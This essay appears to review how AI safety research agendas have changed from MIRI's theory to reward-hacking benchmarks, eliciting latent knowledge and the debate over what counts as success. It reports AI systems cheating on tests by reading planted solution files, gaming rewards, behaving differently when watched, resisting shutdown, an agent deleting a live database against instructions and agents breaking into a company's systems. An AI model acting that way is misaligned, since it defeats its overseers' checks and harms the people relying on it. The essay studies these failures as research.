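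Some early AI safety researchers wanted a formal understanding of what problem an AI system should solve and why it could be expected to solve it. Their model was chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could do this, but the idea helped programmers explain why their shortcuts worked. This standard of understanding did not depend on any existing AI system, so new systems could not make it obsolete. But experiments on real systems could provide very little evidence of whether the theory was on the right track.

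The agenda's clearest success came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The method is far too slow to use, but it answers much of the question about logical uncertainty.

It also helped MIRI raise money. The funder Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably. But the agenda seems to have attracted few people. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop their own approach to alignment.

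MIRI itself moved on from its 2014 agenda in stages. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on new, more engineering-heavy research, much of it unpublished. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work begun in 2017 had "largely failed"; he was not referring to the 2014 agenda. MIRI continued to support research on agent foundations and counted two theoretical projects of that kind as its most interesting public work of 2020.

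In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It said that it had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. By the end of 2024, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

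MIRI concluded that the field would not solve MIRI's 2014 problems soon enough, but not that they had been the wrong problems. One employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". Employees have a stake in that judgement, but small groups such as Dovetail continue this kind of theoretical work.

### Problems that researchers could start on at once

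In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues avoided superintelligence scenarios because they thought these led to imprecise speculation. They wrote about the machine learning of their time, including classifiers and *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

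| Problem | What might go wrong | Suggested test or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster | Move a block past obstacles that change position every time |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it closes its eyes | Pursue a goal in a world where the agent can distort its own senses |
| Scalable oversight | It has too little human feedback to learn what people want thrown away | Learn almost as fast when only 10% of attempts show a reward |
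| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Avoid predictable disasters in varied toy environments |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It uses factory cleaning methods in an office | Perform well in unfamiliar conditions, or recognise that it isn't |

None of these tests was meant to define a complete solution. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues wanted researchers to move from toy worlds to realistic ones, and eventually to show that a method worked in entirely new applications. The tests gave researchers an easy first experiment but no agreed point at which the problem would count as solved.

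Test environments soon followed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small grid worlds covering four of the five problems. Each world had a score, hidden from the agent, for whether the agent behaved as its designers intended. This score matched the agent's reward in some worlds but not in others. Two advanced reinforcement-learning agents of the time failed to solve the worlds satisfactorily. OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016) had reported that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its collection of training environments, and in 2019 the company released a separate set of environments for safe exploration.

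The most influential work was on scalable oversight. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots. But Christiano had co-written the 2016 list, and its discussion of scarce feedback drew heavily on an essay of his, so the list partly recorded research he already planned to do.

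Several of the other authors also stayed involved with these problems. In 2021, Amodei and Chris Olah helped found Anthropic, and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the third of the four lists. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a survey from the same year, calls the 2016 paper a "landmark" and cites one method that avoided side effects "to some degree" by having the agent treat its stated reward as an incomplete account of what the designer wanted.

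### What real accidents added

The cleaning robot example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has a designer and an office, but no employer, regulator or competitor. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argued that this left out much of what causes accidents. They compared three of the original paper's five problems with real cases. Their paper cites nothing later than 2020, so it predates most language-model products.

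One case studied under the problem of safe exploration was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An operator was on board to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. Managers could review recordings of operators but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car's Autopilot system but relied on it too much. Both cars had working controls that let a person intervene, so a better interruption mechanism would not have been enough.

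Raji and Dobbe somewhat overstate the case when they give Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause of the crash in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and attributed contributing failings to the company's culture. Uber's software also failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. This resembles distributional shift, one of the two problems on the 2016 list that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. The list covered part of what went wrong, but not managers' failure to check on their staff.

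In Raji and Dobbe's case about side effects, Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. This case is different because the harm was not an accident from the company's point of view. A designer can correct a badly specified objective, but a company that benefits from the harm may not want to. Raji and Dobbe add that building AI also harms people who never use it, such as badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

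"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" matched scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law limited access to patient records, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles instead of experience with patients. When a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers, the evidence included only four lung-cancer patients, and Watson did not adjust its advice. This case fits the 2016 description of scalable oversight fairly well, since easily obtained signals replaced what doctors cared about. But the hospital could also have decided that machine learning was the wrong tool.

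One reply to Raji and Dobbe is that AI safety won over machine-learning researchers because its list was narrow and technical. Winning them over was certainly part of the plan. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and OpenAI noted that many researchers wondered how much safety work was possible yet. Myers's finding that scientists rarely move far from their existing work also supports the reply. Someone who trains neural networks could start on the vase problem within a week, but would have little to offer on how Uber should supervise its drivers.

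It is less clear that the plan worked. DeepMind's gridworlds are the obvious example of success, but DeepMind researchers had already co-written a safety paper before the 2016 list appeared. The reply also explains why one list for one audience was narrow, but not why the field should have waited for someone else to write a list for managers and regulators.

### Larger models and a wider list

By 2021, language models such as GPT-3 were acquiring abilities that nobody had specifically trained them to have. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) addressed the safety of such models and of the agents they expected to follow. They called the paper a roadmap, but it is a research agenda with no dates. Its four areas are robustness (coping with rare events and deliberate attacks), monitoring (detecting hazards inside or around a model), alignment, and systemic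 safety (the wider setting in which people use AI).

This last area partly answers Raji and Dobbe's objection. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss competitive pressure, organisations that operate hazardous technology reliably, and the danger that too many false alarms will make staff ignore real ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes the 2021 list as broader than the 2016 one. But most of the 2021 list's proposals are still for technical research, such as using machine learning to detect cyberattacks or help leaders make decisions. It does not propose studying why a company's managers fail to use the safety measures they already have.

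Most entries call for better methods or new benchmarks without specifying what level of performance would count as solving the problem. Calibration is an exception. If a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on many occasions, it should rain on about 70% of them. Greater scale had nearly solved this problem for one kind of test by 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on text. OpenAI also reported that the model became much less well calibrated after the further training that made it a useful assistant.

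Hendrycks later founded the Center for AI Safety, which organised a workshop in 2022 under the same four headings and then offered prizes for safety benchmarks. He and his co-authors became more critical of such benchmarks. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", they found that scores on many of them rose almost automatically as models became generally more capable, so a company could present gains in general capability as progress on safety. Researchers who followed the 2021 advice to build benchmarks could therefore easily have worked on problems that were going to shrink anyway. Hendrycks has since put much of his effort into public statements and policy.

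### Two hundred problems for newcomers

The last of the four lists was mainly meant to recruit people. In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who had worked on mechanistic interpretability at Anthropic, began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* as a series of posts. He graded the problems by difficulty so that beginners could choose suitable ones. Most were about transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Many concerned toy models with only a few layers, or GPT-2, which was already almost four years old.

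A solution was usually a convincing explanation of how part of a network produced a particular behaviour, preferably supported by changing that part and seeing whether the behaviour changed as predicted. Researchers could attempt this on an ordinary computer with free software that Nanda had written. He later mentored many junior researchers. Together, the list, software and mentoring made the field easier to enter, much as Thurston's notes and workshops did for 3-manifolds. Because their effects were combined, it is impossible to tell how many recruits the list would have attracted alone.

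One group of problems was about *superposition*. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. From 2023, researchers made apparent progress with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate these overlapping concepts, and hundreds of people joined the effort. But Anthropic had published an influential study of superposition three months before Nanda's list, so much of this work would probably have happened without the list.

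By then Nanda was leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders were disappointing at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler method did better on unfamiliar examples: a *linear probe*, which estimates whether something is present by adding up a model's internal signals with fixed weights. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. Under their new approach, which they called pragmatic interpretability, they would start from a task that mattered for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure whether it helped.

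This changed what counted as success. Under the 2022 list, someone who fully explained how a small model performed addition had solved a problem, even if nobody could use the answer. Under the later approach, that person would also need to show that the explanation helped with something else. Other interpretability researchers still defend the original ambition. The DeepMind team's results are decent evidence against one method on one type of task, but they can't show that detailed reverse-engineering will never be useful.

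### Ten years of reward hacking

A system *hacks* its reward when it scores well without doing what its designers intended. The robot in the 2016 paper was rewarded for seeing no mess, so it could earn the reward by closing its eyes. Amodei and colleagues traced the problem to several general causes. For instance, an agent may have only an imperfect view of its goal, or a measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so once a system tries hard to increase it. That December, OpenAI described a real example from a boat-racing game. Its agent had learned to collect points by circling a lagoon, catching fire and hitting other boats as it went, and it never finished the race.

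In 2017, Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to test for reward hacking, based on a boat-racing agent that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cited the boat again but called the problem *proxy gaming* and compared it with attacks that fool a neural network. The name "reward hacking" survived, and by 2026 researchers were mostly using it for coding agents that cheat on tests.

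Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the 2017 gridworlds to language models as text. The models saw the grid and the available moves but were not told the goal. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, collecting reward without going around the track. This resembles the original failure, but GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 on the visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07, so GPT-5-mini seems to have been playing badly rather than exploiting the reward.

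Their result in "Absent Supervisor", where an agent can take a shortcut through a forbidden square, also needs care. Under the usual rules, as given in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a supervisor is present half the time, the hidden score always loses 30 points for the shortcut, and the visible reward loses them only under supervision. An agent that always took the shortcut would therefore have an average visible reward 15 points above its hidden score. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7 and GPT-4.1-mini's was 14.4. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that the models used the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The environment was built to reveal a different danger, that an agent behaves well only when watched.

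Some apparently safe behaviour was also accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, but only because it wrongly treated the square that interrupts the agent as an item to collect. Çağatan and Zhao found stronger evidence of reward hacking when they trained smaller models on the visible reward. The models' visible scores rose, but their hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell.

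Coding tasks are closer to how people now use these systems. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and put a folder containing the solution and the tests where the agent could find it. Software recorded any attempt to open those files. The researchers ran five models without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

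| Instruction to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files | Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% of runs | 47.7% of runs |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because developers can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole they don't know about. The figures in the top row are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the notice only explains what the files are for. An agent that read the files and had not been warned broke no explicit rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. People could reasonably disagree about whether that was cheating.

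Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two older benchmarks for reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in the first and on at most 2% in the second. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, cheated most often of the four on the new benchmark but least often on the first of the older two. All three research groups say they are measuring reward hacking, but a developer choosing the most trustworthy model would get a different answer depending on the test.

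Other studies suggest that a problem's difficulty affects whether models cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the answers from the environment, and nearly every model still searched for them. The models looked through the project's history and then the rest of the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that they learned this habit in training environments where answers were easy to find. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, offers some support, though from only one pair of models. A DeepSeek model with extra reinforcement learning cheated substantially more than a closely related one without it. In July 2026 the problem reached beyond test environments when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

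Some of the remedies for reward hacking have also changed greatly since 2016. Amodei and colleagues suggested ten, including capping the total reward and preventing an agent from learning how its reward was calculated. Asking the agent not to cheat was not an option, because agents at the time did not understand instructions. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive elsewhere. They found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider damage.

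One of the ten suggestions, the "trip wire", has lasted. Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 that developers introduce deliberate weaknesses that would alert them if an agent exploited one. Roth and colleagues' planted folder works similarly. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing something less obvious. Roth and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their software records only the cheating they planned for.

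### Solved, dissolved, renamed or urgent

A problem is *solved* when researchers accept an answer to the original question. It is *dissolved* when a change in technology removes the conditions that created it. It may also be *renamed*, with little change in substance, or become *urgent* because something once hypothetical now happens in systems people use. A problem can change in more than one of these ways.

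| Problem | System its authors had in mind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty (2014) | An ideal reasoner | Largely solved in theory, with no practical method |
| Corrigibility (2014) | A smarter-than-human agent | Unsolved in theory, urgent since experiments in which models resisted shutdown |
| Learning from scarce feedback (2016) | A reinforcement-learning agent | Solved well enough to train chatbots |
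| Safe exploration (2016) | A robot learning in the real world | Partly dissolved, because language models do most of their trial and error in software |
| Side effects (2016) | An agent that knows only its reward | Partly dissolved, though agents still cause damage |
| Reward hacking (2016) | A reinforcement-learning agent | Briefly renamed, now urgent |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks (2021) | A model that writes code | Urgent |
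| Superposition (2022) | A small transformer | Partly solved, with doubts about how useful the answer is |

The side-effects problem shows that a danger can outlast the research question it prompted. In 2016 the difficulty was that nobody could write a penalty for every object a robot might break. A language model learns from its training text that people don't want their vases broken. But in 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Developers now need to explain why a system takes actions that it could have described beforehand as damaging.

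The term "scalable oversight" now refers to a harder problem than it did in 2016. Then, it mostly meant using a small amount of feedback to learn what people want. Now it usually means supervising a system on tasks where the supervisors can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who reports "progress on scalable oversight" could mean either problem.

AI safety's goals have been fairly stable, so this record only partly supports the claim that the field lacks a stable target. People still want systems that accept correction and do what their designers intended, and even authors with very different outlooks chose similar problems. In 2016 MIRI compared its two agendas with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and found "a fair bit of overlap". Several problems that sounded speculative when researchers listed them have since appeared in real systems. In 2021, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues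 called the severity of automated cyberattacks "speculative" and warned that models might learn to behave differently under observation.

The test cases have changed a great deal, which CASP showed need not be a weakness. But AI safety has no equivalent of CASP's distance score, as the three conflicting benchmarks for reward hacking show. In a gridworld, the designers write the hidden score, so they can calculate exactly how far an agent falls short. Nobody has such a score for whether an agent did an office job properly, so researchers have to choose something they can detect, such as opening a forbidden file, and different choices rank the models differently.

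New systems have also changed how useful a solution is to the field. A student who began a doctorate on safe exploration for robots in 2018 would have finished as the field was turning to language models. The work might still be useful in robotics, but far fewer safety researchers would have been interested in it. MIRI's problems were not tied to any particular system, so new systems did not make them less relevant, but MIRI stopped giving them priority anyway.

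### A list that promises less

Anthropic's Alignment Science team took a looser approach in its 2025 recommendations for technical research. Team members each described problems they considered important, then grouped the problems into categories such as measuring alignment, monitoring a model while it works, and overseeing systems smarter than their supervisors. They called the list a "tasting menu" and did not claim it was comprehensive. They lacked the capacity to pursue many of the topics themselves, and they offered no funding or supervision to people who took them up.

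The team admitted that some of its questions were "vague or ill-defined", such as whether a model has goals and whether it ever hides them. It published them anyway because the answers might affect decisions about releasing a model. A stricter list, like the Clay Mathematics Institute's, would have had to omit these questions.

But the menu also contains a quite precise experiment on reward hacking, under the heading of systematic errors in oversight. Researchers start with a correct measure of success and deliberately add mistakes to it. They make sure a model understands the mistakes, train it on the flawed measure, and then use the correct one to check whether the model exploited them. This resembles the gridworlds, which also separate a visible reward from a hidden score, but here the system can read an explanation of its own reward. Researchers could repeat the experiment on each new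 generation of models.

The list's loose form makes it easier to drop a topic later, since the team never promised to maintain the list or defend its priorities. It also makes a large part of the field less likely to crowd into the same few problems. However, a researcher who solves a listed problem has less assurance that anyone will care. The list shows that at least one person at Anthropic found the problem interesting, but not how many colleagues agreed, whether it matters more than the next item, or what result would persuade the company to change how it trains its models.

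## Disagreement over what counts as success in AI safety

Most AI safety researchers would include deception on a list of open problems. Suppose someone develops a training method that reduces the rate at which a model lies under pressure from 40% to 10% on a standard test. Some researchers would call this real progress, and others would say it has little to do with the problem they had in mind. More than 100 people could contribute to the Singapore Consensus without having to settle this question.

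### Four verdicts on one method

The simplest criterion is that present models should fail less often. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, apply it to ten kinds of failure that public tests already measure, though they acknowledge that the tests are only proxies. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, relies on it more heavily. He told Transformer that he left his job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. If he is right, a series of modest improvements to present models, including the paper's new method, may be all the field needs.

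Nate Soares of MIRI wants methods that will still work on systems more capable than people. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the training that kept its behaviour in line does not carry over. He would consider it an enormous advance to build a highly capable system that predictably made as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, but he thinks nobody knows how to keep such a system pursuing even that goal. By his standard, a drop in lying among present models is weak evidence of progress, because the lies that matter most would come later, when systems are more capable.

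Many people hold both views to some degree. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But he told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. He and Soares disagree mainly about how much developers can infer about future models from success with current ones.

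Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute want a strong argument that a particular system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that a new system is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that systems rated 99% safe turn out safe about 99% of the time. A new training method would be one piece of evidence in such an assessment. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, says companies need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation.

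Raji and Dobbe judge safety by what happens to people. They would count a more honest model as progress only if companies used it and fewer people came to harm. Such a model could still help a landlord screen out tenants unfairly, and a company could ignore its warnings.

These criteria can conflict. If developers train a model until it passes every honesty test they have, those tests become weaker evidence that the model is safe. Mathematicians resolved the ambiguity in Hilbert's tenth problem by agreeing on what a "process" was, but AI safety researchers can't settle their dispute just by choosing a definition, because they also disagree about how future AI systems will behave.

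### Getting a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in 2021 with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's doors and traps, and the owners watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owners will think the diamond is safe. The system may have predicted the theft, but the owners need a way to get it to report this.

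They could train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But people can only mark its answers in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that passes on what the AI system knows would get full marks, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera is misleading, which is when people can't tell which answer is right, so collecting more training examples of the same kind doesn't help.

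Christiano and his colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so anyone could refute a proposal by describing a plausible situation in which the reporter would mislead people. This made ELK unusually well-posed for an AI safety problem. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, awarded 32 prizes for ideas, but no proposal solved the problem.

Other researchers have worked on easier versions of the problem. In 2023 Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets for training models to detect when something has tampered with the measurements people rely on. They knew the true answers, so they could score each method. Their best methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible score. Someone who wants present models to fail less often would call this progress, but someone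 who wants a worst-case guarantee has learned only that some methods sometimes work when people already know the answer.

Soares doubts that even a good reporter would be enough. In an imagined conversation with Greenblatt, which he warns may misrepresent Greenblatt's real view, he considers using one to catch a system as it begins to contemplate deception. He objects that the system's concepts might quickly become too strange for the reporter to follow. He suggests that a scientist who had scanned mammals' brains throughout evolution might have learned to decode vision, then found the same tools useless when humans began to do abstract mathematics. If the reporter became capable enough to keep up, people would need a way to keep it honest too. Some researchers count ELK among the hard problems, but Soares thinks this plan for using it assumes away the hardest one.

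### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and concepts, argues in his 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field is streetlighting, and he uses ELK as an example. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would develop a shared paradigm and progress faster. By 2024 he thought a paradigm was partly forming, but around the wrong problems.

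The main part of his argument is about selection and doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. He imagines two graduates new to the field, Alice and Bob (also the names of two language specialists in the model of scientific races). Alice spends a few months on ELK, while Bob spends them on *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Alice learns why ELK is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob's work makes a catastrophe less likely, but anyone can see that he has produced something.

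Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and that each year 60% of those on the hard problem leave, compared with 20% of those on the easy one. After three years, about six people remain on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one, so nearly nine in ten of those left are working on the easy problem.

But the numbers would be the same if the hard problem were hopeless and the easy one well worth solving. Wentworth accepts that, under this model, the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. Selection can explain why people and money go to the easy problems, but he needs a separate argument to show that those are the wrong problems.

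He thinks companies make the effect stronger. In his example, a chief executive wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser says that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has a view that, if interpreted loosely, seems to permit racing. The executive adopts the second view and funds research based on it, whether or not it is more likely to be true.

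Wentworth also describes how he thinks people end up working on easier questions. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that if something tampers with the sensors, people can no longer detect mistakes, check solutions or give the system useful feedback. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without trustworthy sensors, can't think of anywhere to start, and goes back to easier questions. She finds a justification only afterwards, for example that her work will help with near-term systems that can then solve the rest. Most often, he says, she never asks whether the easier work helps with superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful.

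He mainly blames recruitment for this. Many people enter the field through university clubs, and he thinks most of them lack the technical background to start making progress on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and have them form a largely separate community. Myers's results suggest that people so far from the field could be expensive to attract. A separate community might protect unfashionable ideas, but it would hear less from people who disagree with it.

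### The replies

Some researchers interpret the same history in the opposite way. Early theorists often assumed that an AI system had unlimited computing power, or that a clear boundary separated its reasoning from the outside world. Neural networks turned out to have limited computing power and internal workings that people can examine and alter. These researchers think experimenting on neural networks was a sound response to new evidence, and that the field's mistake was waiting so long to do it. Speculating about ideal agents can also be more fun than running experiments, so people may choose abstract problems for reasons that have as little to do with importance as Bob's.

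MIRI's record partly supports this reply, since its work on logical uncertainty produced an elegant theory but no practical method. However, the reply only shows that researchers learn from experiments about the systems they test, and those lessons may not hold for much more capable systems.

Others argue that tractable problems teach lessons that researchers will need for the hard ones. They cite language models, whose early versions critics dismissed as shallow imitation that avoided the real problem of understanding. Training larger versions eventually produced abilities that many of those critics had thought would need a completely different approach. Work can therefore make progress on a hard problem without appearing to. But like other success stories, this one leaves out the approaches that looked shallow and turned out to be so.

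Some people who share Wentworth's concerns agree with this reply that a field usually makes progress by working outwards from what it can do, and that alignment researchers might eventually solve the hard problems this way, but they don't expect it to happen in time. Wentworth makes an exception for interpretability, which he thinks might be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects. So the dispute is partly about how soon AI systems will greatly exceed human abilities, and someone who expects that to take decades has much less reason to worry about Bob.

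A further reply is that the charge is hard to test. Wentworth takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers readers to other essays for the arguments. He also says that people who are avoiding a hard problem will always find another justification, so even a good defence of a researcher's work can't count against his theory. Some of his critics answer that nearly all the alignment researchers they know are trying to solve the central problem, but their acquaintances are hardly a representative sample.

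Parts of the argument could still be tested. Funders could record which problem each newcomer chose, follow the newcomers for several years, and ask those who switched problems why. This would show whether people leave hard problems faster and whether funders reward visible output. It would not show which problems were important. To learn that, researchers might have to wait until much more capable systems exist and see which earlier work helped.

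### Counting the agendas

*Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives some figures on where the field's effort goes. Its compilers took 13 problems, based on a list that the researcher David Dalrymple published in 2023, and counted the research agendas that address each one. They call the problems "noncanonical" and say that each belongs to one particular view of the field.

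Of the agendas reviewed, the largest group, 29, addressed goals that fail to carry over correctly to new situations. Another 24 addressed the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six addressed corrigibility. One addressed the worry that a "pivotal process", meaning an action sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe, might itself require dangerous AI. None addressed the related worry that the plans for such an action would be too complex for people to understand.

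Having few agendas on corrigibility does not necessarily mean that the field neglects it, because an agenda can be one person's side project or the work of a large company team. The same agenda can also appear under several problems. "Value is fragile and hard to specify" is a much broader heading than the ones about pivotal processes, so it would probably have more entries even if researchers cared equally about all of them. Some of the problems are partly political. Only three agendas address the danger that someone else will deploy an unsafe system first, but a review of technical research would miss most of the work on treaties and regulation.

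The counts don't settle Wentworth's complaint either. He might point to the six agendas on corrigibility, but his critics could point to the 26 on the danger that a superintelligent system will fool its human supervisors, which is close to the difficulty that Carol turned away from. A count records what research is supposed to address, while Wentworth's complaint is that much research with the right label doesn't address the hard part. No one knows how many agendas a problem needs either, since one good agenda might be enough and 24 might all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

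A list can also stay in use after its author's estimate of the danger has changed. According to Transformer, in January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Someone using the 2025 counts to decide what to fund would want to know about this change, although it does not show that his 13 problems matter less.

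### Benchmarks and ratings as measures of success

Even when researchers agree on a score, it may not measure safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised this concern. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked across dozens of models how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many benchmarks also tracked the amount of computing power used in training.

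A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may make fewer factual mistakes, and fewer mistakes can mean less harm. But a funder need not pay safety researchers for gains that would have come anyway. Hendrycks and his co-authors go further and propose defining AI safety research as the pursuit of goals that are empirically separable from general capability. That definition would exclude some goals that people concerned about harm in society consider worthwhile.

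The 2024 correlations come from an earlier generation of models, so a benchmark that correlated with capability then may not do so now. Chen and colleagues compare the same model before and after a short period of extra training, which makes a gain on a safety test much less likely to come from a general improvement in ability. They also test each trained model on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but only to check that it hasn't got worse.

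People could instead ask experts which research matters most. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts from universities, companies and civil society to rate research areas from a list of 105. They gave each area they rated a score from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how likely it was to reduce harm from AI significantly, and another for tractability, meaning whether $10 million could bring significant progress. The separate scores are useful because they let a funder look for areas that are important but hard, where Wentworth thinks the field does too little.

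The survey is less useful for judging how much the whole field agrees. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged experts to rate only the areas they knew, so two experts may have rated almost entirely different areas. This avoids uninformed guesses, but specialists may overrate their own areas, as the conservation survey by Jucker and colleagues suggested. Averages can also hide disagreement. Five experts who all give an area a 3 produce the same average as five who give it 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, but a funder should respond differently to the two groups.

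Experts can give the same score even when they have different ideas of success. Garriga-Alonso and Soares could both give research on honest models a 5 for importance while one is thinking of fewer false answers next year and the other of a superintelligent system that tells the truth about its plans. A future survey could reveal these differences by asking each expert what result would persuade them that an area's main problem was solved.

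### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that the choice of success criterion may soon matter more, because AI agents are already good at improving a score but much worse at research that has no score.

Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and following instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

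A method's score was based on the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on one test, 40% on another and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 37%, but the geometric mean is 29%. If it closes none of the gap on the third test, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

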